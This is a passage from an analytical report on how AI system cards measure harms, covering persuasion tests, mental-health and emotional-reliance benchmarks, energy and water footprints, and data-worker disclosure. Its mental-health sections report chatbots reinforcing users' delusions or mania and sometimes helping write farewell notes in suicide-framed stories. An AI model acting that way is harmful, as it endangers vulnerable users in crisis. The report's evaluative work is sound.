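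None of these figures measures harm, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning something true. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with a chatbot that argued against them. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted for at least two months. On a scale that counts only attitude change, this result would rank as more dangerous than the American election result.

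The experiments may also overstate the effect of a real campaign. Participants agreed to take part and usually stayed for the whole conversation, while most people scroll past political messages. A shift on a survey scale also may not change a vote. But participants normally know they are in a study, and someone who believes a fake account belongs to a neighbor may be less guarded. To judge harm, a tester would need to know whether the claims were true, whether the model concealed its purpose, and what people did afterward, as well as how far their opinions moved.

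### Slow changes and public debate

Google's published design measures attitudes before and after an intervention. It would not detect an assistant that moved someone's views slightly in each of several hundred conversations over a year. Anthropic's campaigns last for weeks within the simulation, but no real person's beliefs change, even though Anthropic's own Tier 2 threshold includes manipulation of beliefs over time. To measure long-term change, a developer would have to follow users for months and compare them with similar people who used a different model or none.

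Small effects are also hard to detect even when they matter. Suppose an assistant causes one voter in 100 to switch candidates. A simple randomized trial would need roughly 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If 50 million voters used the assistant, 500,000 would switch.

Researchers can't measure effects on public debate by adding up changes in individual opinions. Many fake accounts might persuade nobody and still lead people to assume that real strangers online are fake, or make a fringe view look popular enough that others stop arguing against it. Kowal and colleagues worry about political actors cheaply targeting hundreds of thousands of social media users. A developer can test whether its model would help with such a campaign, but to measure the campaign's effect on public debate, researchers would need data from the platforms where it ran, including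 data on people who had never used the model.

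## Mental health and emotional dependence, which entered the cards in 2025

Emotional dependence on a chatbot can also build up over months. OpenAI had no benchmark ready for this harm when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and wrote in the system card that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a post from about the same time, OpenAI listed emotional reliance and mental health emergencies among the areas it was still trying to improve. It had published scores for both by the end of October.

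### Two new tests

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, and published test results on October 27 in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Two of the tests were new. One covers emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The other, called "mental health", covers conversations in which the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania, but not self-harm, which has its own tests. As in OpenAI's other content tests, a language model grades the replies, and the score is the share that pass.

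| Test | August 15 version | October 3 version | Fall in failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | 95% |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 44% |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 | 47% |

OpenAI says in a footnote that it calculated the August model's scores on the two new tests retroactively, because the tests did not exist when that model came out. The August model had been ChatGPT's default for seven weeks when OpenAI released its replacement.

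The failure rate on the mental health test fell from 72.7% in August to 7.4%. OpenAI again chose cases that its existing models handled badly and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic, so the August figure does not measure how often ChatGPT mishandled conversations with people in psychosis.

Choosing the cases this way also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a company collects 100 conversations in which its current model gave a bad reply. That model will score close to zero on them. A new model that makes just as many mistakes, but in different conversations, will score much higher.

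Failures on the two new tests fell by 90% and 95% with the October model, but other evidence suggests a smaller improvement. OpenAI estimated more broadly that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to Platformer, 170 physicians and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer bad ones than GPT-4o. The clinicians' figure may differ partly because GPT-4o is an older model than the August GPT-5. But their figure is probably the best guide to quality, because it does not depend on a language model to judge responses against OpenAI's policies.

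### The same model with a different score

In November 2025 OpenAI made both tests part of its regular checks before release. These are the results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025):

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Instant, August 15 | 0.251 | 0.688 |
| GPT-5 Instant, October 3 | 0.944 | 0.986 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.883 | 0.945 |
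| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.466 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.684 | 0.785 |

The August model's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.688 in the sixteen days between the two documents, although the model had not changed. OpenAI had said that the tests might change, and it had evidently altered the prompts, the policy or the grader. Scores are therefore comparable between models within one card, but not between October and November.

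The table also shows that GPT-5 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, failed more than half of the mental health test, a result the October figures left out. OpenAI had partly allowed for this. In *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, the post that accompanied the October addendum, it said it was redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

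GPT-5.1 Instant failed the mental health test about twice as often as the model it replaced (11.7% against 5.6%) and the emotional reliance test almost four times as often (5.5% against 1.4%). OpenAI released the model and called both changes slight regressions.

OpenAI also published early results from A/B tests, in which it gives different models to different groups of real users and compares the replies. These results sometimes contradicted the benchmark scores. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking on the emotional reliance benchmark but better with real users, a result in which OpenAI had high statistical confidence. GPT-5.1 Instant scored lower on the mental health benchmark but possibly did a little better with real users.

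The two methods test different situations. The benchmark conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies by older models, so the new model has to break an established pattern. Few real conversations are like that. The A/B tests cover ordinary use, where bad replies are so rare that the estimates had wide error bars, as OpenAI acknowledged.

### Simulated users

Another weakness of a fixed conversation is that the user's messages are written in advance, so they can't respond to what the model says. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, published on May 5, 2026, reports tests in which a simulated user replies to the model and tries to draw out bad behavior. If the model flatters the user's delusion in its third reply, the user may be more deluded in the fourth turn. OpenAI said the method was especially useful where older tests had become too easy.

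The scoring changed as well. The fixed tests grade only the last reply, while the simulations grade every reply and give the share that complies with policy. OpenAI published a longer series of these scores in August 2026:

| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.981 |
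| Emotional reliance | 0.987 | 0.965 | 0.989 | 0.961 |

For emotional reliance, the failure rate rose from 1.1% to 3.9% between the June and August models. OpenAI did not find the increase statistically significant and saw no rise in bad replies in its online experiments. It had given the same explanation in May, when GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant. The increase between June and August may be due to chance, but if the test can't reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 4%, it could also miss a real decline in performance.

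OpenAI's rules for teenagers go further on dependence. The model must not present itself as a substitute for real relationships, and it should encourage teenagers to talk to parents, teachers or other people they trust. In the August tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than the June model in only one of the six categories, emotional reliance (0.921 against 0.937), though that difference wasn't significant either.

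### From avoiding harm to giving good support

A reply can comply with every policy and still fail to help someone in distress. To address this, OpenAI developed a benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts and described it in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), published on September 23, three weeks after the GPT-6 Astra card. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, but this one also covers everyday stress, difficult relationships and caring for someone else.

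MentalHealthBench contains 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages and 5,262 weighted criteria, or about four per conversation, according to an automated news summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026).

OpenAI's October 2026 cards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra have sections on both MentalHealthBench and the simulated conversations under "Health". OpenAI still put the simulations under "Safety" in August, but moved them to "Health" in the GPT-6 Astra card. Readers who look for psychosis or emotional reliance only in the safety chapter of a recent card will therefore miss most of the evidence.

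Developers had already been testing some mental health advice without labeling it as such. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) identifies 610 conversations about mental health in HealthBench, which it notes OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all use in their cards or technical reports. Of the 20 models compared on this subset, the leading ones were statistically tied. Readers can't see such results in a single HealthBench score, because it also counts a model's answers about medication or back pain.

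### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's tests concentrate on suicide and self-harm. Its December 2025 post *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes three tests of increasing difficulty. The first uses single messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of those that showed clear risk. The second uses longer conversations, and Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios. For the third, Anthropic took real conversations users had shared as feedback, kept the replies older Claude models had given, and asked Opus 4.5 to continue. It responded appropriately in 70% of these. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2%, 56% and 36% on the three tests.

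The two models look almost equally safe on single messages and differ greatly only in long conversations, particularly ones that have already gone wrong. This supports OpenAI's decision to test on long conversations that contain bad replies. If a card reported only single-message results, readers would learn little about how safe the model is for users who talk to it for hours.

Anthropic still reports on mental health in its 2026 cards, including the June regression on suicide and self-harm that it addressed mainly through the system prompt. Its figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, because each company grades replies against its own idea of an appropriate response.

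Google's reporting is harder to find, because no heading in the first 92 pages of the Gemini 4 Argon report mentions mental health. Readers who want to compare Gemini directly with ChatGPT and Claude need an outside evaluation.

### What outside evaluators found

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published such a comparison on August 31, 2026. It ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. The 157 simulated users were experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and many were designed as difficult cases. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviors that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

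Transluce's results support the developers' claims of progress. It found that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and more often directed users to human help. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Earlier models from all three companies therefore had a serious problem that buyers could hardly compare using the models' release documents.

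The upper figure of 36% isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's score of 0.981, because the first counts conversations and the second counts replies. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, so roughly ten came from the AI. If 1.9% of replies fail and the failures are independent, about 17% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.981^10). Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would make the true share lower. Still, a model that scores 98% per reply could fail in a noticeable share of conversations, which matters because a vulnerable person experiences the whole conversation.

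Transluce also found problems that a simple test of harmful content might miss. Models often went wrong when they treated a user's situation as a practical task. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes. Setting a rule for this is difficult because novelists also write about suicide, and some people write about their own despair to cope with it.

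Transluce used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their consumer apps with the versions that outside programmers use. It found that the apps were not generally safer, apart from showing banners that point to crisis resources. This weakens a defense that OpenAI has offered for poor test results, that its products have additional protections.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymized information about real conversations, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. This improved the study, but an evaluator that depends on companies for access has some reason not to upset them. Transluce disclosed the conditions, published a template of its legal agreements and released the transcripts, so others can check its judgments.

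Other recent tests partly support these findings. *K-Bench* (2026) covers domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide and self-harm, in conversations of up to 20 turns with synthetic patients, which it checked against real conversations between people and AI. It found that current models can perform "remarkably well" when the danger emerges gradually. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots were good at recognizing distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. This is consistent with Transluce's finding that models have improved at referrals, because they could still be making too few.

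### How many people

None of these tests measures how many users are in difficulty. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates, which The Decoder summarized. In a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. OpenAI also estimated the rate of emotional dependence on ChatGPT at 0.15%.

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimates correspond to about 1.2 million people a week for emotional dependence (800 million × 0.0015) and about 560,000 for psychosis or mania. By September 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion weekly users. At the same rate, at least 1.5 million people would now show signs of dependence each week, though both the models and the users have changed since OpenAI made the estimate.

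Small detection errors can change these numbers a lot. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who are not dependent, it would produce about 400,000 false cases, a third of the total. The method will also miss people who are dependent but never write anything that reveals it.

A weekly figure also can't show how long the problem lasts. If the same 1.2 million people appeared in the estimate every week, they would have a persistent problem. If different people appeared each week, about 62 million would show signs at some point in a year, most of them briefly. These situations call for different responses, and OpenAI would need to follow individual accounts over time to tell which one it faces.

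The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused these problems. Many people have a mental illness before they start using it, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already lonely.

Anthropic published a different kind of estimate in 2025, finding that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", meaning that people sought things like emotional support or relationship advice, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. These are shares of conversations rather than users, and most of the conversations were presumably harmless, so they don't show whether dependence is more or less common among Claude users.

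### What happens to a person over months

OpenAI's benchmark for emotional reliance tests whether replies break a policy, not whether users are harmed. A person could talk to a chatbot every night for six months and gradually stop seeing friends, even if every reply passed. A reply that fails could also do the user no harm.

An example OpenAI published with the October update shows how difficult the judgment can be. ChatGPT ended a reply to a user who preferred talking to it over talking to people by asking what made those conversations feel easier or better. Platformer objected that the question invites the user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking. A therapist might ask something similar to understand why a client avoids people. Whether the question helps or harms depends on what the user does over the following weeks, which a grader can't see.

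OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had studied such effects directly before the benchmark existed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

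Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Non-personal conversations, such as asking for practical advice, were associated with more dependence among heavy users. A test that looks for dependence only in emotional conversations could therefore miss some of it.

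Across all the groups, people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so they can't conclude that heavy use caused these problems. They also had no group that went without a chatbot. If only about 0.15% of users show signs of dependence in a given week, a sample of 981 would be expected to include one or two of them. The trial was therefore suited to finding small changes in ordinary users, but it could provide almost no evidence about rare severe cases.

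*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports larger trials, with 3,532 participants. The researchers adjusted a model's internal workings to make its behavior toward the user more or less relationship-seeking. Participants became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking model, and a month of use did not discernibly improve their psychological or social health. Because the researchers controlled the model's behavior, the trials are better evidence that a developer's design choices affect attachment than the earlier correlation is. However, a month is short compared with the years people may spend using an assistant.

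Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and other institutions have since tried to turn findings of this kind into tests that developers could run before release. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, combined 809 measures from 26 benchmarks and applied them to ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. The models showed desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength. The models did worst at supporting users' own learning, where they avoided undesirable behavior 16.3% of the time.

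ImpactBench covers much more than OpenAI's two tests, including whether a model leaves users able to do things for themselves. But like those tests, it measures the model's behavior, so its scores are only as good as the research linking that behavior to what happens to people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues describe that research as fragmented and mostly retrospective.

Better evidence about severe dependence would require very large groups. A randomized trial would need about 110,000 people using each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.15% to 0.20% of users. Few outside researchers could recruit that many. OpenAI already randomly assigns ChatGPT users to different models in its A/B tests. But in the GPT-5.1 card, it described those tests as relatively small and used them to estimate how often the model gave bad replies.

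## Energy, water and carbon, which are mostly missing from the cards

Developers put very little about energy, water or carbon in their system cards, even though they can find out how much electricity a model takes without volunteers or simulated users. They know how many chips they used and for how long, and data centers meter their power.

In the three-paragraph chapter "Model Data and Training" of the GPT-6 Astra card of September 3, 2026, OpenAI explains how it filters training data, how it teaches models to reason, and why older models' scores may differ from those in earlier cards. The chapter has nothing on the chips or electricity used for training. None of the card's first nine chapter headings refers to energy, water or carbon.

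Some of Google's cards have a heading for the subject but little about it underneath. The 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Flash has a section called "Implementation and Sustainability", where Google names its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips it designs for AI, and describes their speed and memory. Google DeepMind (2026) used the same heading in its July 30 card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a robotics model, and again began with the TPUs. Readers can't work out how much energy the training took from the type of chip alone, because they would also need to know how many chips Google used and for how long. Gemini 4 Argon has two documents to check, the *Safety & Security Report* and a separate card that Google DeepMind's list of model cards dates to October 13.

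Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also had a short section called "Carbon footprint", which referred to a yearly company-wide analysis but gave no figures. Its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no such heading.

The survey by Reuel and colleagues is stronger evidence than headings, because its annotators scored the documents themselves, though it includes no 2026 cards.

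### A fall in reporting, measured in few models

The annotators found no environmental information at release for 109 of the 186 models, even though a developer could score 1 point out of 3 just by naming the type of chip or the running time. Such details counted because an outsider could use them to estimate the footprint.

The average score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. The first figure comes from four models and the second from eleven. An average of 0.18 across eleven models means two points in total, so at least nine of the eleven reports had nothing at all. The yearly averages are again steadier:

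| Year | Models | Average environmental score |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 |

Reporting fell sharply in 2023 and again in 2025, and rose slightly in between. Reuel and colleagues date the decline from the third quarter of 2023, but the average in these release reports was 0.50 in that quarter and 0.79 at the end of 2024.

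The changing mix of developers may explain part of the fall, since academic developers averaged 1.50 on the environment and nonprofits 1.33, compared with 0.59 for industry.

Scores vary more between companies than over time. Meta averaged 2.75 across eight models, while Anthropic scored zero on all nine of its models. The annotators gave zeros to generic remarks as well as to missing information, which probably explains why Anthropic's section on its carbon footprint scored zero. The survey found eighteen third-party environmental evaluations of Google's models and none of Anthropic's.

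Meta's score of 2.75 reflects its Llama models, whose weights anyone could download. It does not cover the Muse Spark models, which came out after the survey. In the April 2025 card for Llama 4, Meta still gave the chip-hours, the power rating of the chips and an estimate of 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases for training.

### Working out the footprint of a training run

Four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

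carbon = chip-hours × power per chip × data-center overhead × carbon intensity

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. The overhead, which engineers call power usage effectiveness, is the data center's total electricity divided by the part that reaches the computers. An overhead of 1.1 means cooling and other losses add 10% to the electricity the computers use. Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity generated.

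Meta's July 2024 card for Llama 3.1 has enough detail for a rough estimate of training energy. Training the largest version took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts.

- Electricity for the chips: 30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW = 21.6 million kWh
- With an overhead of 1.1: 23.7 million kWh
- At 0.38 kg per kWh, roughly the American average: about 9,000 metric tons

Meta's own estimate was 8,930 tons. The same training run would have produced about 950 tons on a grid that runs mostly on nuclear and hydroelectric power, which might emit 0.04 kg per kWh. Location therefore matters more than almost anything else in the calculation, but a developer that rents its computers may not know where they are. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that some providers won't even disclose a data center's zip code.

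Meta also reported a second figure for the same run, which was zero. The 8,930 tons is a "location-based" figure, calculated from the grids that supplied the data centers. The zero is "market-based", meaning Meta subtracted the renewable electricity it had bought elsewhere to match its use. Both methods are standard in corporate accounting. The market-based figure credits a company for buying clean power, but gas plants near the data center may still have burned more fuel because of the training run. A card that gives only one figure should at least state which it is.

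The 700 watts is also an assumption, because it is the chip's maximum rating and covers only the chip. A server with eight such chips can draw about 10 kW at its peak, including its ordinary processors, memory and fans, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip. If Meta's servers had run at that level throughout, they would have used about 80% more electricity. Experiments, failed runs and smaller trial models would add more, and a card that covers only the final run leaves them out.

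Making the chips and buildings also causes emissions. In a study of its TPUs, Google estimated the emissions from manufacturing, transporting and disposing of the hardware, and added a share for data-center construction. It estimated operating emissions from a month of power readings across its whole TPU fleet, including the electricity for cooling. Even this detailed study, by the company that designs the chips and runs the buildings, left out racks, network equipment and auxiliary storage.

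### From a training run to one prompt

The energy used to answer a single prompt depends on how many people share the server. Suppose a server draws 8 kW while it works on 64 conversations at once, and each answer takes 8 seconds. The server uses 17.8 watt-hours (Wh) in those 8 seconds, or 0.28 Wh per answer. Multiplying by 1.1 to cover overhead raises this to 0.31 Wh, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in two minutes.

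If only 16 conversations share the server and its power draw stays the same, each answer uses 1.2 Wh. Developers also use electricity to keep spare machines switched on for busy hours and breakdowns. An estimate that assumes full, busy servers will therefore be too low.

A data center's reported water use depends on whether it includes the water used to generate its electricity. Many data centers cool their machines by evaporating water, which a developer can measure on site. Power plants also consume water, sometimes more than the data center does, but that water doesn't appear on the data center's meter. Replacing evaporative cooling with chillers saves water on site but usually takes more electricity, which can increase water use at power plants.

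### What developers have published outside the cards

In 2025 three companies put numbers on individual answers, none of them in a system card.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.000085 gallons of water. He didn't explain what counted as an average query or whether the figures included idle machines, images or long reasoning. This disclosure would score at most 2 on the survey's scale.

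In July the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2, conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. Training the model and running it for eighteen months caused 20,400 tons of greenhouse gas emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic meters of water. Mistral also reported the environmental impact of generating one 400-token answer (about 300 words). The headline results covered carbon, water and the depletion of minerals, but not electricity.

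Google's figures followed in August, with a paper on its method, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025). Google measured energy use on the machines that serve its Gemini app, whereas earlier research had mostly estimated it from hardware specifications and model size.

| Published figure | Energy | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: average ChatGPT query | 0.34 Wh | Not given | 0.32 mL |
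| Mistral: 400-token answer | Not given | 1.14 g | 45 mL |
| Google: median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.03 g | 0.26 mL |

Mistral's carbon figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is more than 170 times Google's. The companies measured differently, so these ratios don't show how much worse Mistral's model was. Life-cycle analyses usually count the water consumed in generating electricity, while Google counted only its own data centers' cooling water. Google also used market-based carbon accounting. Its 0.03 g for 0.24 Wh works out to about 125 g per kWh, including a share for making the hardware. At the American grid average of 380 g per kWh, the same electricity would cause about 0.09 g. The answers may also differ in length, since Google reported the median prompt without saying how long its answer was. The companies use different hardware too, so some of the gap is probably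 real, but nobody outside them can tell how much.

Google discloses that it would have reported 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24 if it had counted only the AI chips that were actively working. It calls the lower figure an "optimistic scenario" that substantially understates the footprint. The higher figure adds the rest of the server, idle machines and the data center's overhead, but still leaves out training, users' own devices and the internet connection between those devices and the data center.

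A median also doesn't show how much electricity the most demanding requests use. If most people ask short questions and a few ask for long reports, the median will be the electricity used for a short question, even though a large share of the total goes to the reports. A reader would need the mean to estimate the total, and Google didn't give it.

Such figures also go out of date quickly. Google reported that the energy used by a median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year and the emissions by a factor of 44, so cleaner electricity and other changes account for the difference. The 2025 figures are a poor guide to today's models, which reason for longer and often work as agents. But they are close to an outside estimate from February 2025, when the research group Epoch AI calculated that a typical ChatGPT query used about 0.3 Wh, a tenth of the 3 Wh that journalists had often repeated.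 Two companies and an independent group reached similar numbers for a short text exchange, so it is unlikely that any of them was wrong by a factor of ten.

### Agents, and an estimate that needs care

An agent may write and run code for an hour on one request, so a short exchange is a poor guide to its environmental footprint. Fowler, Almatov and Fein (2026) estimated the footprint of such work in *Vals Environmental Impacts Report*. Their company, Vals AI, runs benchmarks of professional tasks in finance, coding, healthcare and law. They entered the number of tokens each model produced on the tasks into EcoLogits, a free tool that estimates electricity, carbon and water from the number of tokens and the size of the model.

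These are their estimates for some of the models, with the energy per task worked out from the total for 2,157 tasks:

| Model | Energy for all tasks | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|
| Ling 3.0 Flash | 23.8 kWh | 11 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 139.7 kWh | 65 Wh |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 459.6 kWh | 213 Wh |
| Kimi K3 | 1,700 kWh | 790 Wh |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1,800 kWh | 830 Wh |

An average task on Kimi K3 would therefore use as much energy as about 3,300 median Gemini prompts. Even on the model that uses the least energy, a task would equal 46 prompts. The comparison is rough because Google measured its figure and Vals estimated its own, but no plausible correction would bring the energy use of an agent's task close to that of a chat message.

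Fowler and colleagues could include only models with published weights, because EcoLogits calculations require the number of parameters in a model and how many are active at once. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't disclose these figures for their leading models, so the most widely used systems are missing. The estimates also depend on an assumed type of hardware. Actual energy use could be much lower if a provider has newer chips or fuller servers, or higher if its servers are half empty.

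The estimates also exclude the energy that a model uses to read its input. This hardly matters for a chat message, but agents read much more, including whole files and the results of every command they run. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a query with 10,000 tokens of input uses about 2.5 Wh and one with 100,000 uses about 40 Wh, compared with 0.3 Wh for a typical short query. Providers avoid some of this energy use by storing text that the model has already read, but the omission still makes the Vals figures too low, probably by more for models that read more.

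Some of the report's text doesn't match its table. According to the text, a full run on Kimi K3 uses as much electricity as an average American home does in a month, but at the table's figure of 865 kWh per month, it uses about two months' worth. The text compares the gap between Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash to charging a laptop twenty times instead of once, but the ratio in the table is 12. The text also describes the footprints of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 as roughly the same, but in the table Kimi K3 uses 3.7 times as much energy as the original V4 Pro and twice as much as the August version.

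The two findings that matter most here hold despite these slips. First, estimated energy use varies about 75-fold between the lowest and highest models, which is more than the likely errors in the method. Second, price is a poor guide to energy use. Kimi K3 costs nearly 15 times as much per output token as DeepSeek V4 Pro, but its estimated energy use is only two to four times as high. Choosing the model with the best score can also mean using more energy for a small gain, since Kimi K3 scored 57% on the tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored only four points lower.

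### What the EU's AI Act requires

Under Article 53 and Annex XI of the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes each model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license are exempt, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

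The public doesn't see this documentation. The developer has to give it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, and those bodies must keep confidential information secret. The Act also requires separate documentation for companies that build products on the model, but it doesn't have to include energy. The one document that every developer must publish, a summary of the training content, doesn't cover energy either.

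The duty also covers only energy, not water or carbon, and an official couldn't work out the carbon from the energy without knowing where the data centers are. On the form in the EU's code of practice for these models, developers report training energy in megawatt-hours. For everyday use, they report only how much computation the model needs for a standard amount of output. A developer can therefore comply fully without customers or researchers learning anything about the model's energy use, and even the AI Office may not learn how much electricity the model consumes once people are using it.

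But the Act weakens one excuse for leaving energy out of a card. A developer that sells a new model in Europe must already have a figure or an estimate for the model's energy consumption, and could add it to the card in one line.

### In the card, or in reports on companies and data centers

There is a good case for reporting these numbers somewhere other than system cards. Climate change depends on total emissions, while the strain on a river or local power grid depends on how much each site takes from it. People who live beside a data center need to know how much water it draws in a dry August, which they can't learn from a per-prompt figure. Public pressure is also mostly about individual sites. Fowler and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data center in their area, and report that Minneapolis, Denver and Seattle have temporarily restricted new ones.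 A bill that Senator Markey and Representative Beyer introduced in March 2026 would make data centers report their environmental effects, and California already requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions.

Figures for a single model can mislead by hiding growth in total energy use. Google's emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44, but its data centers used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, according to its environmental report. Dividing a data center's footprint among models also requires some arbitrary choices, because the same machines may serve several models, run experiments and handle other work. Google warns that its TPU results "do not represent model-level emissions".

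Company totals don't help buyers choose between models. If a hospital wanted an AI system to summarize records, and two models did the job about equally well but one used ten times the energy, the hospital could take that into account only if someone published the energy use of each model. Totals can also be reported by the wrong company. When a developer rents computers from another company, the electricity they use appears in that company's accounts, combined with the electricity used by every other customer.

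By release day, the developer has finished training the model and can report how much energy that took, but it doesn't yet know how much people will use the model. Use can soon consume more energy than training did. At a billion prompts a day and 0.24 Wh each, a model would consume 240,000 kWh a day and pass the 23.7 million kWh estimated above for Llama 3.1 in about 99 days. A card released with the model can't give the total energy of use, but it could report the energy per task on a fixed set of tasks, including long agent tasks, just as it reports benchmark scores. The developer already runs such benchmarks before release and would only have to record the power.

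System cards should report training energy and energy per task, along with a sentence on what the developer counted. Water use belongs mainly in reports on individual data centers, because a liter matters more in a desert than beside a large lake, and the same model may run in both places on the same day.

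## Data workers, jobs, privacy and copyright, which are seldom measured in the cards

Developers know about the electricity, labor and data used to make a model, but they rarely describe them in its card. They or their contractors pay people to write example answers, rank the model's replies, and read violent or sexual material so that filters can learn to block it. They also choose which books, websites and conversations to train on.

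### The people who prepare the data

Reuel and colleagues found that only 8.06% of first-party reports covered data and moderation labor, which would be 15 of the 186 release reports in their survey. Judging by the quarterly averages, those 15 scored about 1.5 out of 3 for detail. None of the 33 models released between April and September 2025 scored above zero. Google and Cohere averaged 0.67, OpenAI averaged 0.24, and Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral averaged zero.

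In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "human trainers" among the sources of its training data but doesn't describe them there. The matching chapter of the September card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't mention them. The "Crowd workers" paragraph in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has no figures. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it would work only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices, but readers can't check such a promise without knowing what the workers were paid.

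OpenAI gives a little more detail in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires. It writes that it and its vendors create training data, and that it worked with "experienced professionals" on examples of office work. The form, dated September 2, doesn't include the number of workers, their countries or their pay, and the EU's template doesn't require these details.

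A useful disclosure would give the number of workers for each type of task and country, with their typical and lowest hourly pay. It would also report how many hours people spent on disturbing material and whether they could get counseling or switch tasks without losing income. An overall average would not be enough, because it can hide very low pay. If a developer paid 900 experts $60 an hour and 2,100 content labelers $2 an hour, the average would be $19.40.

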